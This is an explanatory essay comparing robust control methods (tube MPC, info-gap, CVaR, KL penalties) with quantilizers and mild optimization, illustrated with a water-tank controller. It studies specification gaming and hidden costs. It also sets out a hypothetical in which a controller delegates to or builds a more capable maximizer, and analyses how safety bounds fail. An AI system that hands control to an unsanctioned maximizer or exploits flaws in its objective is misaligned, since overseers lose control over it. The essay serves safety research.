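Ben-Haim illustrates the theory with a beam fixed at one end. The designer chooses how the thickness varies along the beam, and wants low mass and low peak stress. For a given mass, the shape with the lowest peak stress under the estimated load is a straight taper, thinner towards the free end, which makes the stress the same everywhere. If the designer sets the stress limit at exactly that value, the beam has zero robustness, because any increase in the load across the whole beam pushes the stress over the limit.

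Ben-Haim concludes that optimizing performance minimizes robustness. The beam example supports a narrower conclusion, because the taper that optimizes performance is also the most robust shape for every achievable stress limit. Allowing a higher stress increases the calculated robustness by loosening the requirement, without changing the beam.

If the material sets the stress limit, the designer has to add mass to the beam. The load that a tapered beam can carry at a given stress grows with the square of its mass. Adding 10% to the mass of the lightest beam that can carry the estimated load lets it carry 21% more than the estimate.

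Settling for less therefore adds robustness only if the designer uses the slack to absorb errors. An operator who would accept 9 m of water but still fills the tank to 10 m has gained no protection against overflow.

The theory has more to offer when designs differ in their sensitivity to error. Ben-Haim (2024), in *Vibration Suppression with Uncertain Load*, considers a beam that must not swing beyond a critical angle. Its robustness is

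(critical angle − predicted angle) ÷ sensitivity to load errors

The tank's formula has the same form, with a sensitivity of 2. A design with a slightly larger predicted swing can be more robust if its sensitivity is much lower. In the numerical example, stiffening the beam worked better while the estimated load was acting on it and damping worked better afterwards, so the most robust design depends on when the requirement applies.

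A similar reversal can occur in an animal's choice of where to feed, one of the cases in Ben-Haim (2020), *Lecture Notes on Robust-Satisficing Behavior*. Suppose an animal expects 100 units of energy if it stays where it is. Another patch should yield 120, but getting there uses 10. An optimizer moves, because it expects 110 units instead of 100. If the animal needs only 30 units to survive, staying succeeds if the current patch yields at least 30% of its estimate, while moving succeeds only if the other patch yields at least 33% of its own. Under robust satisficing, the animal therefore stays if it needs less than 50 units and moves if it needs more.

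The same notes use robust satisficing to explain a well-known experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn contains 49 white and 51 black balls, and another contains 100 white and black balls in an unknown mixture. Most people prefer to draw from the first urn whether the winning color is black or white. No single estimate of the unknown mixture makes both choices maximize the chance of winning. But someone who wants a choice that tolerates errors in the estimate may well choose the first urn both times. The experiment is evidence about how people choose, but it doesn't show that they choose well.

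### Is info-gap a local worst-case analysis?

Moshe Sniedovich, an operations research specialist, has long criticized info-gap theory, including in *Fooled by local robustness* (2012). He argues that it is a form of worst-case analysis and examines only the neighbourhood of the estimate. That limit matters because Ben-Haim intends the theory for severe uncertainty, when the estimate may be far from the truth. Ben-Haim writes that even the best models are "wrong in ways we perhaps cannot even imagine".

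A modified tank shows how a local analysis can mislead. Suppose one design has a set-point of 9.6 m. A second has a set-point of 9.7 m and a relief valve that removes all of any inflow larger than 0.16 m in a step. The first design tolerates disturbances of up to 0.2 m. The second can overflow if disturbances between 0.15 and 0.16 m keep arriving, so its robustness is only 0.15 m. Info-gap theory ranks the first design higher because its robustness measure depends only on the smallest disturbances that can cause a failure, and not on the effects of larger ones. Yet a sluice that adds 5 m of water would flood the first design and leave the second unharmed.

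Ben-Haim replies that his method isn't an ordinary worst-case analysis, because h has no upper limit and so there is no worst case to identify. The designer only determines how far the uncertainty can grow before failure becomes possible. He does accept the description "worst-case-up-to-α", where α is his symbol for h. His reply answers the charge that the method needs a known bound on the error, but not the charge of locality, because the sets beyond the first failure don't affect the ranking.

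Locality does no harm in the original tank, which has no relief valve. Higher inflows are always worse there, so a lower set-point, which tolerates larger disturbances, also withstands every disturbance that a higher one does. It therefore can't have a higher chance of overflow, whatever the probabilities are. This agrees with another argument in Ben-Haim's notes, that in many situations the most robust adequate choice is more likely to succeed than the one with the best predicted outcome.

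The feeding example doesn't have this property. Comparing 30% with 33% treats equal percentage errors in the two patches as comparable. If the animal's estimate of the other patch is much more reliable, moving may give it a better chance of survival even though staying has the higher robustness score. Judging which option is safer requires some view of how likely the errors are, and the theory was meant to work without one.

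### Why satisfice at all?

In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) raise a similar worry about robust satisficing as a rule for long-term policy. They assess Robust Decision-Making, a method from the research organization RAND, rather than info-gap theory. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, an article from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, describes this kind of analysis for flood protection. Planners test policies across many plausible futures, use the results to find new options such as a different flood wall, revise the set of futures and repeat. The futures don't have to lie near a single best estimate, so Sniedovich's objection about locality applies less to this approach.

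Mogensen and Thorstad first discuss whether robust satisficing is plausible only because it implicitly relies on probabilities. Suppose one flood wall works in 90 of 100 simulated futures and another works in 70. The first looks safer if the futures are about equally likely, but the count is little evidence that it is safer if the 30 futures in which the second wall fails are all far-fetched. Yet robust satisficing is meant for cases in which planners don't have reliable probabilities.

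Their second challenge is whether there is enough reason to satisfice rather than optimize in a way that takes robustness into account. In the tank example, an operator who needs 9 m and follows robust satisficing chooses 9 m over 9.6 m, giving up 0.6 m of water to raise the tolerated disturbance from 0.2 to 0.5 m. If disturbances never exceed 0.2 m, the extra tolerance has no benefit, but the operator still gives up the water because the rule assigns no value to water above the required level. The rule also excludes a set-point of 8.99 m, however much the extra centimetre of margin might help.

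Such a sharp threshold makes sense when the requirement marks a real failure, like the stress at which a beam breaks. Ben-Haim advises designers to make the stress limit only as strict as they need, and treats lower stress as desirable but not required. In the tank, where more water is always better, any threshold is partly arbitrary. A designer can instead plot robustness against the water level and choose a point on the curve, but must then decide how much water to give up for a given amount of extra tolerance. Mogensen and Thorstad offer this kind of optimization as the alternative.

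## Is a controller with a safety margin a mild optimizer?

A tube controller gives up 0.4 m of water because its forecasts may be wrong. It still picks the highest level that its tightened limits allow, 9.6 m. It accepts a lower score but searches just as hard, whereas mild optimization means searching less hard. By most tests the controller is therefore not a mild optimizer, although one branch of MPC comes closer. The most useful comparison is with the quantilizer, a mild optimizer with an exact definition and a proven bound.

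### How a quantilizer works

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, introduced the quantilizer in 2016. It needs a score for each action, a number q between 0 and 1, and a *base distribution*, which gives the probability that some trusted source, such as a group of human operators, would take each action. The quantilizer then

1. ranks the actions by score
2. keeps the highest-scoring actions that together make up a share q of the base distribution
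3. draws one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

With q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the operators. Carey (2019) points out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that as q approaches zero, the quantilizer becomes an optimizer that considers only actions the operators might take.

The bound concerns costs that the score leaves out. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, which can be zero but not negative. Let D(a) be the probability of the action under the base distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The actions that the quantilizer keeps have a total base probability of q, so it divides each of their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. All other actions get probability zero, and an action that straddles the cut-off keeps only part of its share. For every action, therefore,

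Q(a) ≤ D(a) ÷ q

Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected hidden cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected hidden cost of the base distribution

A 10% quantilizer's expected hidden harm is at most ten times the operators', and a 1% quantilizer's is at most a hundred times. These bounds hold whatever the harm is and whichever actions cause it, so the designer only has to believe that the operators' own choices cause little of it on average.

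Taylor also proved that no strategy has a better guarantee of this kind. If a strategy takes some action more than 1/q times as often as the operators do, the whole hidden cost might come from that action, and the bound fails. If it takes an action the operators never take, that action's hidden cost could be any size without affecting the operators' average. Among strategies that stay within the 1/q limit for every action, the quantilizer has the highest expected score, because it gives the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows before giving any to the rest.

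The same argument applies to any system that picks a single point from a continuous range, because each exact value has a base probability of zero. Carey notes that this includes systems that maximize a weighted sum of the score and similarity to human behaviour. It also includes a tube controller that always chooses 9.6 m.

### A vibration at 9.6 metres

Suppose operators choose the tank's set-point uniformly from 9 to 10 m. At set-points from 9.59 to 9.61 m, the pumps make the tank wall vibrate, which damages it. Neither the model nor the objective includes this.

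The operators' set-points fall in the harmful band 2% of the time, and the tube controller's fall in it every time. A 10% quantilizer that ranks set-points by height draws only from 9.9 to 10 m, which is outside that band.

This result is partly luck for both machines. If the disturbance bound were 0.19 m instead of 0.2 m, the tube controller would choose 9.62 m and miss the band. If the band lay between 9.94 and 9.96 m, the quantilizer would hit it 20% of the time. The quantilizer can't exceed 20% for a band of that width, wherever it lies, because it can be at most ten times as likely to hit the band as the operators, who hit it 2% of the time. The tube design sets no limit below 100%.

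The quantilizer is much worse at keeping water in the tank. With Gaussian disturbances and a feedback gain of 0.5, the tank overflows in about 34% of steps under the quantilizer. Under the tube controller, it never overflows if disturbances stay within 0.2 m, and overflows about once in 3,800 steps if they are Gaussian. The quantilizer's bound holds here too, but it isn't much help. The tank overflows in 4.6% of steps under the operators, so the bound allows up to 46% under the quantilizer.

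This comparison slightly understates what a quantilizer can do, because the designer knows where the rim is and can use that knowledge in the base distribution. If the designer removes all set-points above 9.6 m, a 10% quantilizer draws from 9.54 to 9.6 m. The tank then never overflows while disturbances stay within their bound, and the set-point falls in any given harmful band 2 cm wide at most a third of the time. The tank's level averages only 3 cm lower than under the tube controller. The margin protects against bad forecasts and the random draw against harms that nobody modelled, and a designer can use either one without the other.

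### Where the quantilizer's bound fails

The strength of the bound depends on how safe the base distribution is. If the operators' own choices carry a 1% chance of disaster, a 10% quantilizer may have a 10% chance. MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of Taylor's work, lists this dependence as a weakness of the method, along with poor behaviour in repeated games.

Repetition increases risk the most when harm depends on several actions together. Suppose a weak seam gives way only if the set-point is above 9.9 m for three steps in a row. Operators who choose independently at each step do this once in 1,000 tries. A 10% quantilizer that makes a new draw at each step does it every time, so its risk is 1,000 times theirs. Quantilizing whole three-step plans limits the risk to ten times theirs, or 1%, but the number of possible plans becomes enormous as plans get longer.

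*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* addresses part of this problem. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which each action can change the situation for the next one. The paper replaces the general hidden cost with a hidden penalty at each step. With this change, the best policy can choose each action from the current state alone. To account for the weak seam, the state would have to include a record of recent set-points.

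The proof also fails if hidden effects can be beneficial. Suppose every set-point below 9.9 m has a hidden benefit of 1 unit, and every set-point above it does 9 units of hidden damage. The operators' choices have an average hidden cost of zero, since 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. The bound, ten times that average, is also zero, yet the quantilizer does 9 units of damage every time. Carey proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or arbitrarily bad, only exact imitation has any guarantee. If hidden losses have a cap but hidden gains don't, either imitation or plain maximization has a better guarantee than a quantilizer between the two.

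Choosing a very small q brings back the problems of maximization. *Take Goodhart Seriously* examines what happens when a system selects a smaller and smaller top share by a proxy score. Selection remains useful if the true goal has heavier tails than the error in the proxy. If the error has much heavier tails, the highest scores come mostly from large errors, and further selection eventually lowers the expected value of the true goal.

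A large q also has a drawback. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, notes that a quantilizer would probably not achieve good long-run outcomes if they are very improbable to begin with.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, the score was a hopping robot's average forward lean, but the real aim was to move forward without falling. A robot trained to maximize the score leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers did better than maximizers on the real aim in all three tasks, but a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, and only at q = 1%. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

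One of those two was a pinball game, the only task to which the theoretical bound applied. The bound assumes that the quantilizer can sample from the exact base distribution, but Carey's had to learn from recorded human play. The top 1% of the 380 pinball recordings is about four games, which is very little to learn from. A researcher who works on risk-averse AI called how to train a quantilizer an open problem in a reader discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization.

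### Does the controller stop searching?

Ordinary tube MPC doesn't limit how hard the solver optimizes. The solver has the same objective as before and looks for the best plan in a smaller set. Arbital describes the same pattern in a system designed to have little impact on the world, which might try so hard to push its side effects towards zero that it breaks any impact measure with a subtle flaw. Similarly, the tank's optimizer pushes against the 9.6 m limit as hard as it used to push against 10 m, so it will run into any unmodelled harm at 9.6 m.

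*Suboptimal MPC* is the best reason to give a different answer. In 1999, Scokaert, Mayne and Rawlings proved that an MPC controller can be stable without ever finding the best plan. Pannocchia, Rawlings and Wright (2011), in *Conditions under which suboptimal nonlinear MPC is inherently robust*, extend the result. At each step, their controller starts from the shifted old plan, the same device that tube MPC relies on for feasibility. It may then apply any new plan that meets three conditions:

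- The plan respects all the limits.
- It costs no more than the shifted old plan.
- Close to the target, it also costs no more than the terminal cost of the current state.

The last condition ensures that the inputs die away as the state reaches the target.

A tank without disturbances shows why this is enough. The target is 9.6 m, the level starts at 8.6 m, and the cost of each step is the square of the distance from the target plus the square of the input. A plan that halves the distance at every step has a total cost of 1.67, while the best plan has a total cost of about 1.62. After one step of the halving plan, the distance is 0.5 m and the remaining cost is 0.42. The remaining cost has fallen by 1.25, which is the cost of the step just taken. Even if the solver never improves on this plan, the remaining cost falls to a quarter of its previous value at each step, and the level approaches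 9.6 m.

Real controllers use this result because they have limited time to compute. The algorithm in *Iterative State- and Control-Dependent Model Predictive Control* (2026) applies the shifted plan unless the solver has found one that lowers the cost enough, so stability doesn't depend on how many iterations the solver completes. *REAP-T* (2025), a toolbox for MPC that may have to stop early, similarly accepts an unfinished solution only if it has a lower cost than the starting one. This works only if the shifted plan is built properly. Lee warns that repeating the last input may not give an acceptable ending, and that a good starting plan doesn't guarantee feasibility once the problem has changed.

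A margin can even make it safer to stop the solver early. An unfinished solution may break the solver's limits slightly. In *Linear model predictive control based on approximate optimal control inputs* (2013), Necoara, Nedelcu and colleagues use the solver's estimate of this violation to tighten the limits, so the margin covers errors in the optimization instead of errors in the forecast.

Suboptimal MPC stops searching early, but it is not designed to favor mild plans. Its conditions set an upper limit on the cost but no lower limit, so the best plan always qualifies, and Pannocchia and colleagues treat optimal MPC as a special case. Satisficing has the same gap. A faster computer would also find better plans in the time available, removing whatever restraint there was.

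In some designs the restraint disappears even without a faster computer. Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano (2026), in *Suboptimal and Reduced-Order MPC via Timescale Separation*, run a solver for only a few iterations between measurements, and each time it resumes where it left off. They prove that with fast enough sampling, the system settles at its target and the solver's inputs there are optimal. They tested the method on a simulated two-link robot arm with a motor at only one joint.

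Still, the stability proof allows a mild controller. It covers every plan that meets the conditions, so a designer could have the controller pick among those plans at random. The conditions force the state towards the target whichever plans the controller picks, so the random choice would affect only the path the state takes. This works if people have chosen the target sensibly, but it would not protect against a harmful one.

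Stopping early also does not make the controller more robust. Pannocchia and colleagues find that suboptimal MPC has the same kind of built-in robustness to small disturbances and measurement errors as optimal MPC, a result they call "somewhat surprising". But they expect suboptimal MPC to tolerate smaller disturbances than optimal MPC does.

### Does it guard against a wrong objective?

A safety margin guards against violating the limits the designer wrote down. It can also reduce harm from a wrong objective, as when a lower water level happens to spare a weak wall, but the method isn't designed to do this. Tube MPC models uncertainty in the next state but assumes the cost function is exact.

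A maximizer can do well with a slightly wrong objective if the error has a bound. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause a catastrophe, gives the calculation. Suppose the specified score and the true value differ by at most ε for every available policy. Let A be the policy with the highest specified score and B the one with the highest true value. Then

- the true value of A is at least its score minus ε
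- the score of A is at least the score of B
- the score of B is at least its true value minus ε.

So A's true value is at most 2ε below the best possible. This resembles the tube's guarantee, but it relies on a bound on the objective instead of the disturbance.

However, the bound has to hold for every policy, including those that only a strong optimizer would find. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that an error that looks small on tested examples may be much larger for the policies that optimization reaches. A quantilizer needs only the weaker assumption that the operators' average hidden cost is small.

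The vibration shows how much this can matter. Suppose the damage is as bad as losing 5 m of water, and leave overflows aside. The operators' average hidden cost is then 2% of 5 m, or 0.1 m. If the harmful band can lie anywhere, the guarantees are as follows:

| Method | Average set-point | Largest expected damage | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube controller | 9.6 m | 5 m | 4.6 m |
| 10% quantilizer | 9.95 m | 1 m | 8.95 m |
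| 50% quantilizer | 9.75 m | 0.2 m | 9.55 m |
| Operators | 9.5 m | 0.1 m | 9.4 m |

The 10% quantilizer has a much better guarantee than the tube controller but a worse one than the operators it learned from. The extra 0.45 m of water doesn't make up for the additional 0.9 m of risk. Here the best q is close to one half. With a larger hidden cost, the designer should copy the operators.

Robust control can also handle uncertain objectives. The designer could list several possible objectives and choose the plan whose worst score among them is highest. This would protect against objective error, and some soft optimizers are mathematically equivalent to a worst-case calculation of this sort. But someone must describe how the objective might be wrong, and neither a margin nor a tube does that. If none of the listed objectives includes the vibration, the planner will again settle on one set-point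 without accounting for it.

### Does its restraint persist as the model improves?

With a gain of 0.5, the tank's margin is twice the disturbance bound. If better forecasts reduce the bound from 0.2 to 0.05 m, the set-point rises from 9.6 to 9.9 m. With perfect forecasts, it would rise to 10 m and the controller would behave exactly like plain MPC.

Control engineers treat it as an advantage when a controller becomes less cautious as it learns. *Bayesian Risk-averse Model Predictive Control with Consistency and Stability Guarantees* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents such a controller. It assigns a probability to each possible value of the system's unknown parameters and updates these probabilities after every measurement. At each step, it prepares for the worst of the values that remain credible. If learning succeeds, only the true value remains credible, and the controller just minimizes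 the expected cost.

Li and colleagues treat random disturbances separately, by averaging over them, so only the caution about unknown parameters disappears. A controller with a perfect model of the tank would still need a margin for rain that nobody could forecast. But that margin, too, depends only on how well the controller can predict the water level.

Even with perfect forecasts, a quantilizer with q at 10% still samples from the top tenth of the operators' range instead of always choosing the single best set-point. This restraint may waste water, but only greater confidence in the objective would justify reducing it. A perfect forecast of the water level doesn't show whether the wall will vibrate or whether the fields below the tank need water.

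### Would it refuse to hand over to a maximizer?

A capable system may be able to change its own program or build another system. Mild optimization then fails if the easiest way to do the job is to become or build a maximizer. Arbital treats this as the main unsolved part of the problem and calls the missing property *reflective stability*. A satisficer lacks this property because it may build either another satisficer or a maximizer, as both meet the required level of performance.

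The tank controller can't create a stronger optimizer or hand control to one, because it can only change the water level. Its safety margin does nothing to prevent this. Arbital makes an exception for systems of this kind, which carry out fixed, known steps and build nothing more complicated than a pocket calculator. But the exception only covers systems whose steps don't themselves maximize, and the steps of ordinary tube MPC do.

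Suppose the designer adds an action that connects a second, more capable controller. This controller removes the whole error at each step, so it needs a margin of only 0.2 m and can plan for 9.8 m instead of 9.6 m. If the planning problem accounts for the smaller margin, tube MPC will choose the action because it improves the score. Suboptimal MPC could choose it too, provided the resulting plan was feasible and scored better than the old one. To prevent this, the designer would have to anticipate the action and forbid it with a separate constraint.

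A quantilizer has some built-in protection against handing control to a maximizer. If operators do this once in 10,000 decisions, a 10% quantilizer that uses their behavior as its base distribution does it at most once in 1,000. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can therefore avoid delegating even when this would raise its expected score, as long as delegation is very unlikely under the base distribution.

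The protection weakens over time. If the quantilizer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a handover at each decision, the probability of at least one handover in 1,000 decisions is 63%, compared with about 10% for the operators. The protection is also weak if operators delegate often. If they pass 5% of decisions to a powerful optimizer and these decisions rank among the top 10% by score, the quantilizer would delegate half the time.

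Arbital adds that it is unclear what counts as delegation. Even installing a thermostat adds a device that pushes part of the world towards a particular state. A complex system may have many points where picking the highest-ranked option is just as easy as picking a good one at random. A test for delegation to a maximizer would have to detect every such point, and nobody has a general definition that covers them all.

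### Could worst-case constraints make optimization milder?

Suboptimal MPC allows mild plans. A more ambitious idea is to choose constraints that only mild plans can satisfy. This hope has come up in discussion of the Open Agency Architecture, a plan for safe AI that its originator later developed into the Safeguarded AI programme.

Under this plan, people would build a formal model of the world, and an AI system would search for a policy that provably does its task without serious harm in that model. The model would use a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the proof would have to hold for the worst distribution in the set. A harmful policy might look acceptable under most distributions but would fail under one that represents the harm. Since each member is still a probability distribution, a policy wouldn't have to survive every conceivable accident, so sensible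 policies could pass. The policies that pass might be doing a new and milder kind of optimization, different from both maximizing and satisficing.

This is still a hope, with no worked example so far. The discussion concluded that a small example should exist if the idea is sound. It also raised the difficulty that a capable system searching for a provable policy would tend to exploit any flaw in the model or the theorem.

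The tank is a small example of worst-case planning, and it counts against the simplest version of the idea that such planning makes a controller a mild optimizer. The tube controller's plan has to work for every disturbance of up to 0.2 m, but the controller is still a maximizer, with a set-point of 9.6 m. A larger bound would only lower the set-point.

Worst-case reasoning can produce mild behaviour in the tank, but only if the designer applies it to costs the objective leaves out instead of to disturbances. Arbital describes quantilizing as maximizing expected value against an adversary who can make some outcomes arbitrarily bad, but can only do limited harm on average to someone who follows the base distribution. If the tank's controller always chose 9.6 m, such an adversary would put all the harm there. The best response is to spread the choice over many good set-points, so that no single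 one is worth attacking.

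## Where do robust control and soft optimization share the same mathematics?

Spreading the choice over many set-points protects the tank against an adversary who chooses hidden costs, while robust control plans against an adversary who chooses disturbances or changes their probabilities. In two cases, a method from one field uses the same formulas as a method from the other. In the first, a player can raise the probability of any event only up to a fixed multiple of its original value. In the second, the player has no such limit but is penalized for moving away from the original probabilities.

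### A limit on probability ratios

A quantilizer chooses its probabilities Q(a) to solve this problem:

maximize the sum of Q(a) × U(a) over all actions a, with Q(a) ≤ D(a) ÷ q for every action

Here U(a) is the score of action a and D(a) is its probability under the base distribution. CVaR, which Schießl and colleagues use as a constraint, solves a problem of the same form:

maximize the sum of P′(w) × L(w) over all disturbances w, with P′(w) ≤ P(w) ÷ ε for every disturbance

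L(w) is the loss that disturbance w causes, P(w) is its probability under the model, and P′(w) is the altered probability that the adversary chooses. In both problems, the chosen probabilities must sum to 1.

The solutions also match. The quantilizer keeps the top share q of the base distribution, and the adversary selects the worst share ε of the model's distribution by giving the most harmful disturbances as much probability as the limit allows. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) therefore interpret CVaR as the expected cost under the worst modelling error of a given size.

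If operators choose the tank's set-point uniformly between 9 and 10 m, a 10% quantilizer's set-points average 9.95 m, which is the level of water an agent expects to store. If the level itself were random and uniform over the same range, its CVaR at ε = 10% would also be 9.95 m, but this would be a level an engineer has to plan for.

A quantilizer applies the limit to the agent, whereas CVaR applies it to the adversary and leaves the controller free to pick any single input. Lowering q from 10% to 1% therefore lets the agent optimize harder, while lowering ε by the same amount makes the controller more cautious. As ε approaches zero, the controller plans for the worst disturbance the model allows.

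### When the limit applies to a whole run

Chow and colleagues extend the result to many steps. Their adversary multiplies the probability of each transition by some factor, and the product of these factors along any path can be at most 1/ε. The worst expected total cost then equals the CVaR of the total cost. In an example from *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), with ε = 10%, the adversary raises the probability of a bad transition from 0.1 to 1, and this factor of ten reaches the limit.

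If the adversary got a new allowance at each step, the product could reach 1,000 after three steps. Chow and colleagues consider that version very conservative, because the controller has to plan for the worst at every step. With a quantilizer, though, renewing the allowance is dangerous. The same multiplication made one that drew afresh at each step 1,000 times as likely as the operators to break the tank's weak seam.

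To plan with a single allowance, Chow and colleagues' algorithm treats the current value of ε as an extra state variable and, after each transition, multiplies it by the factor the adversary applied. The adversary often gives good outcomes a probability of zero. If one of them happens anyway, ε drops to zero and the controller plans for the worst possible cost from then on. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* shows that this caution is unnecessary, since the controller can maximize expected value in those situations without making the CVaR worse.

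### Quantilization in Markov decision processes

In the quantilizer's game against an adversary, suppose that the hidden cost is never negative and averages at most η under the base distribution. The adversary does the most damage by putting all of it on the action with the highest ratio Q(a) ÷ D(a), so the agent's guaranteed value is

expected score − η × (largest ratio of Q to D)

In the vibration example, where η was 0.1 m, a quantilizer's guaranteed value is 10 − q/2 − 0.1/q metres. Its maximum is 9.55 m, at q = 0.45.

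*Computing an exact quantilal policy* solves this game for a Markov decision process. Each policy spends a certain share of its time in each state, with later steps counting for less. The adversary assigns a penalty to every state, subject to a limit on the average penalty that a trusted reference policy would pay. The method finds the best policy with a linear program, whose unknowns are the guaranteed value and how often each action occurs in each state. The program maximizes the guaranteed value under three conditions:

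- The frequencies add up to 1 and agree with the transition probabilities.
- The policy never visits a state that the reference policy never visits.
- For every other state, the guaranteed value is at most the average reward minus η times the ratio of the two policies' shares of time there.

The policy then chooses each action in proportion to its frequency in the current state. If all inputs are rational, an algorithm can find an exact solution in polynomial time.

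The method assumes the transition probabilities are known and lets the adversary choose penalties, whereas Chow and colleagues assume the costs are known and let the adversary change the transition probabilities.

### A price on moving probability

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL(Q, D) = the sum of Q(a) × ln(Q(a) ÷ D(a)) over all actions a

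It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose that an agent maximizes

expected score − β × KL(Q, D)

where β is the price of one unit of divergence. The best policy is

Q\*(a) = D(a) × exp(U(a) ÷ β) ÷ Z

where Z is the average of exp(U ÷ β) under D, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove this, solve the formula for the score, which gives U(a) = β ln Z + β ln(Q\*(a) ÷ D(a)). Substituting this into the objective gives, for any policy Q,

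expected score − β × KL(Q, D) = β ln Z − β × KL(Q, Q\*)

The last term is zero for Q\* and lowers the total for every other policy. So Q\* is the only optimal policy, and its objective value is β ln Z.

In risk-sensitive control, the adversary solves the same problem. It changes the model's distribution P to a more harmful P′ and pays a price λ per unit of divergence. By the same algebra, the most it can achieve is

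λ × ln(average of exp(L ÷ λ) under P)

and the controller chooses its inputs to make this as small as possible. *Dynamic Programming* (2024), a textbook, uses this identity to show that planning against a worst-case model with a KL price is the same as having risk-sensitive preferences. If λ is large, the expression is close to the average loss plus its variance divided by 2λ, so the controller dislikes variability as well as loss.

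For the tank with Gaussian disturbances, suppose the loss is the upward disturbance in metres and λ is 0.05 m. The adversary moves the average disturbance from 0 to 0.2 m, a divergence of 2, and incurs a penalty of 2λ = 0.1 m. The controller therefore treats a disturbance that averages zero as a loss of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 m.

If the loss is the square of the disturbance, as in the linear-quadratic regulator, λ must be above 0.02 m². At lower values, the adversary can always make a larger change that increases the loss by more than the penalty, so the worst case is infinite and the controller has no finite value to minimize.

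*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (2022) shows that a popular learning method that rewards randomness is a special case of an exponential criterion like this one. But the sign is different, since a KL-penalized agent moves probability towards good outcomes. β ln Z is therefore always at least the operators' average score, as in a risk-seeking valuation of their policy, so the shared formula doesn't make the agent averse to risk.

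### The hidden cost behind a KL penalty

A KL-penalized agent is cautious about something else, namely costs that its score leaves out. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, which can now be negative. Assume that the average of exp(c ÷ β) under the base distribution is at most some number M. The formula for the adversary's best result applies to any function, including c, so for every policy Q

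expected hidden cost − β × KL(Q, D) ≤ β ln M

The expected hidden cost is therefore at most β × KL(Q, D) + β ln M. An adversary can reach this limit exactly by choosing c(a) = β ln(Q(a) ÷ D(a)) + β ln M. After subtracting the worst hidden cost, the agent's guaranteed value is

expected score − β × KL(Q, D) − β ln M

The last term doesn't depend on the policy, so the policy with the best guarantee is Q\*. The KL-penalized agent plays its best response to an unknown cost, even if the designer added the penalty for another reason.

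In *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) prove this for multi-step problems with M = 1. Whenever the adversary lowers the reward for one action, it must then raise the reward for another action in the same state. In their simulated grid world, an agent earns 5 points for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. When the agent is next to the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for stepping towards it and raises the reward for stepping towards the water. A heavier KL penalty protects the agent against larger reward changes but lowers its guaranteed value.

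All the actions of the best policy are equally good against the worst hidden cost. For the tank with β = 0.1 m, the adversary subtracts 0.23 m of value at the rim and adds 0.77 m at a set-point of 9 m, leaving every set-point worth 9.77 m.

A KL penalty and a quantilizer's limit protect against different hidden harms. Suppose operators take an action once in a million decisions, and it causes a hidden harm of 5 m. This adds almost nothing to their average harm, so the 10% quantilizer's bound rises by only 0.00005 m. The KL bound rises by about 3.6 m because it uses an exponential average, which gives the action much more weight. If a faulty gauge makes this action appear to give 11.5 m of water, the KL-penalized agent takes it 97% of the time, while the quantilizer takes it at most once in 100,000 decisions.

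The exponential average works better when hidden effects can be beneficial. In the earlier example, with hidden benefits below 9.9 m and 9 units of damage above it, the quantilizer's bound was zero. With β = 1 unit, the KL formula gives an upper bound of 9.0 units on the same quantilizer's expected damage, almost exactly the true figure.

KL penalties are already common in AI training. In a reader discussion of *Explained simply quantilizers*, one commenter notes that training on human feedback usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. Another simple method is to draw N actions from a trusted policy and take the best. The same commenter writes that both methods are optimal in their own sense if carried out perfectly, but that existing training algorithms seem to fall short of the best trade-off between reward and divergence. For the tank, with operators who choose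 uniformly, the three methods compare as follows:

| Method | Average set-point | Largest ratio to operators' probabilities | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% quantilizer | 9.95 m | 10 | 2.3 |
| Best of 10 draws | 9.91 m | 10 | 1.4 |
| KL price of 0.1 m | 9.90 m | 10 | 1.3 |

The ratio of 10 in the last row depends on the scores. With the faulty gauge, it would be close to a million.

### When is a regularized policy a robust policy?

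Reinforcement learning trains a policy by rewarding good results, and many algorithms add a *regularizer*, a term that depends on the policy itself. The most common is the *maximum-entropy* bonus, which rewards randomness and is equivalent, up to a constant, to a KL penalty towards the uniform policy. Researchers had noticed that policies trained this way often perform well when the environment changes.

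*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) gives a general reason for the shared mathematics. It proves that for any convex penalty, the regularized policy is also optimal for a problem without the penalty, in which an adversary has chosen the worst possible reward. The adversary is itself penalized for departing from the original reward, and with the entropy bonus, the adversary's penalty grows exponentially as it cuts the reward further. In this sense, a soft optimizer still maximizes a reward, but with a KL penalty on the policy, all its actions are equally good under the adversary's reward, so maximizing that reward alone would not favor the same randomization.

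*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) extended the argument to changes in the dynamics. In one experiment, Eysenbach and Levine trained a robot to push a puck to a goal, then put a barrier in the way. A policy from standard training always used the same route and almost always hit the barrier, while the maximum-entropy policy used many routes and often got around it.

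However, their theorem on dynamics guarantees robustness for a given reward only if the agent trains on a more pessimistic one, which combines the logarithm of the original reward with a bonus for states where the outcome is more random. Calculating that bonus generally requires knowing the dynamics, unless the randomness is about the same everywhere. Eysenbach and Levine also found robustness only with a fairly large entropy bonus.

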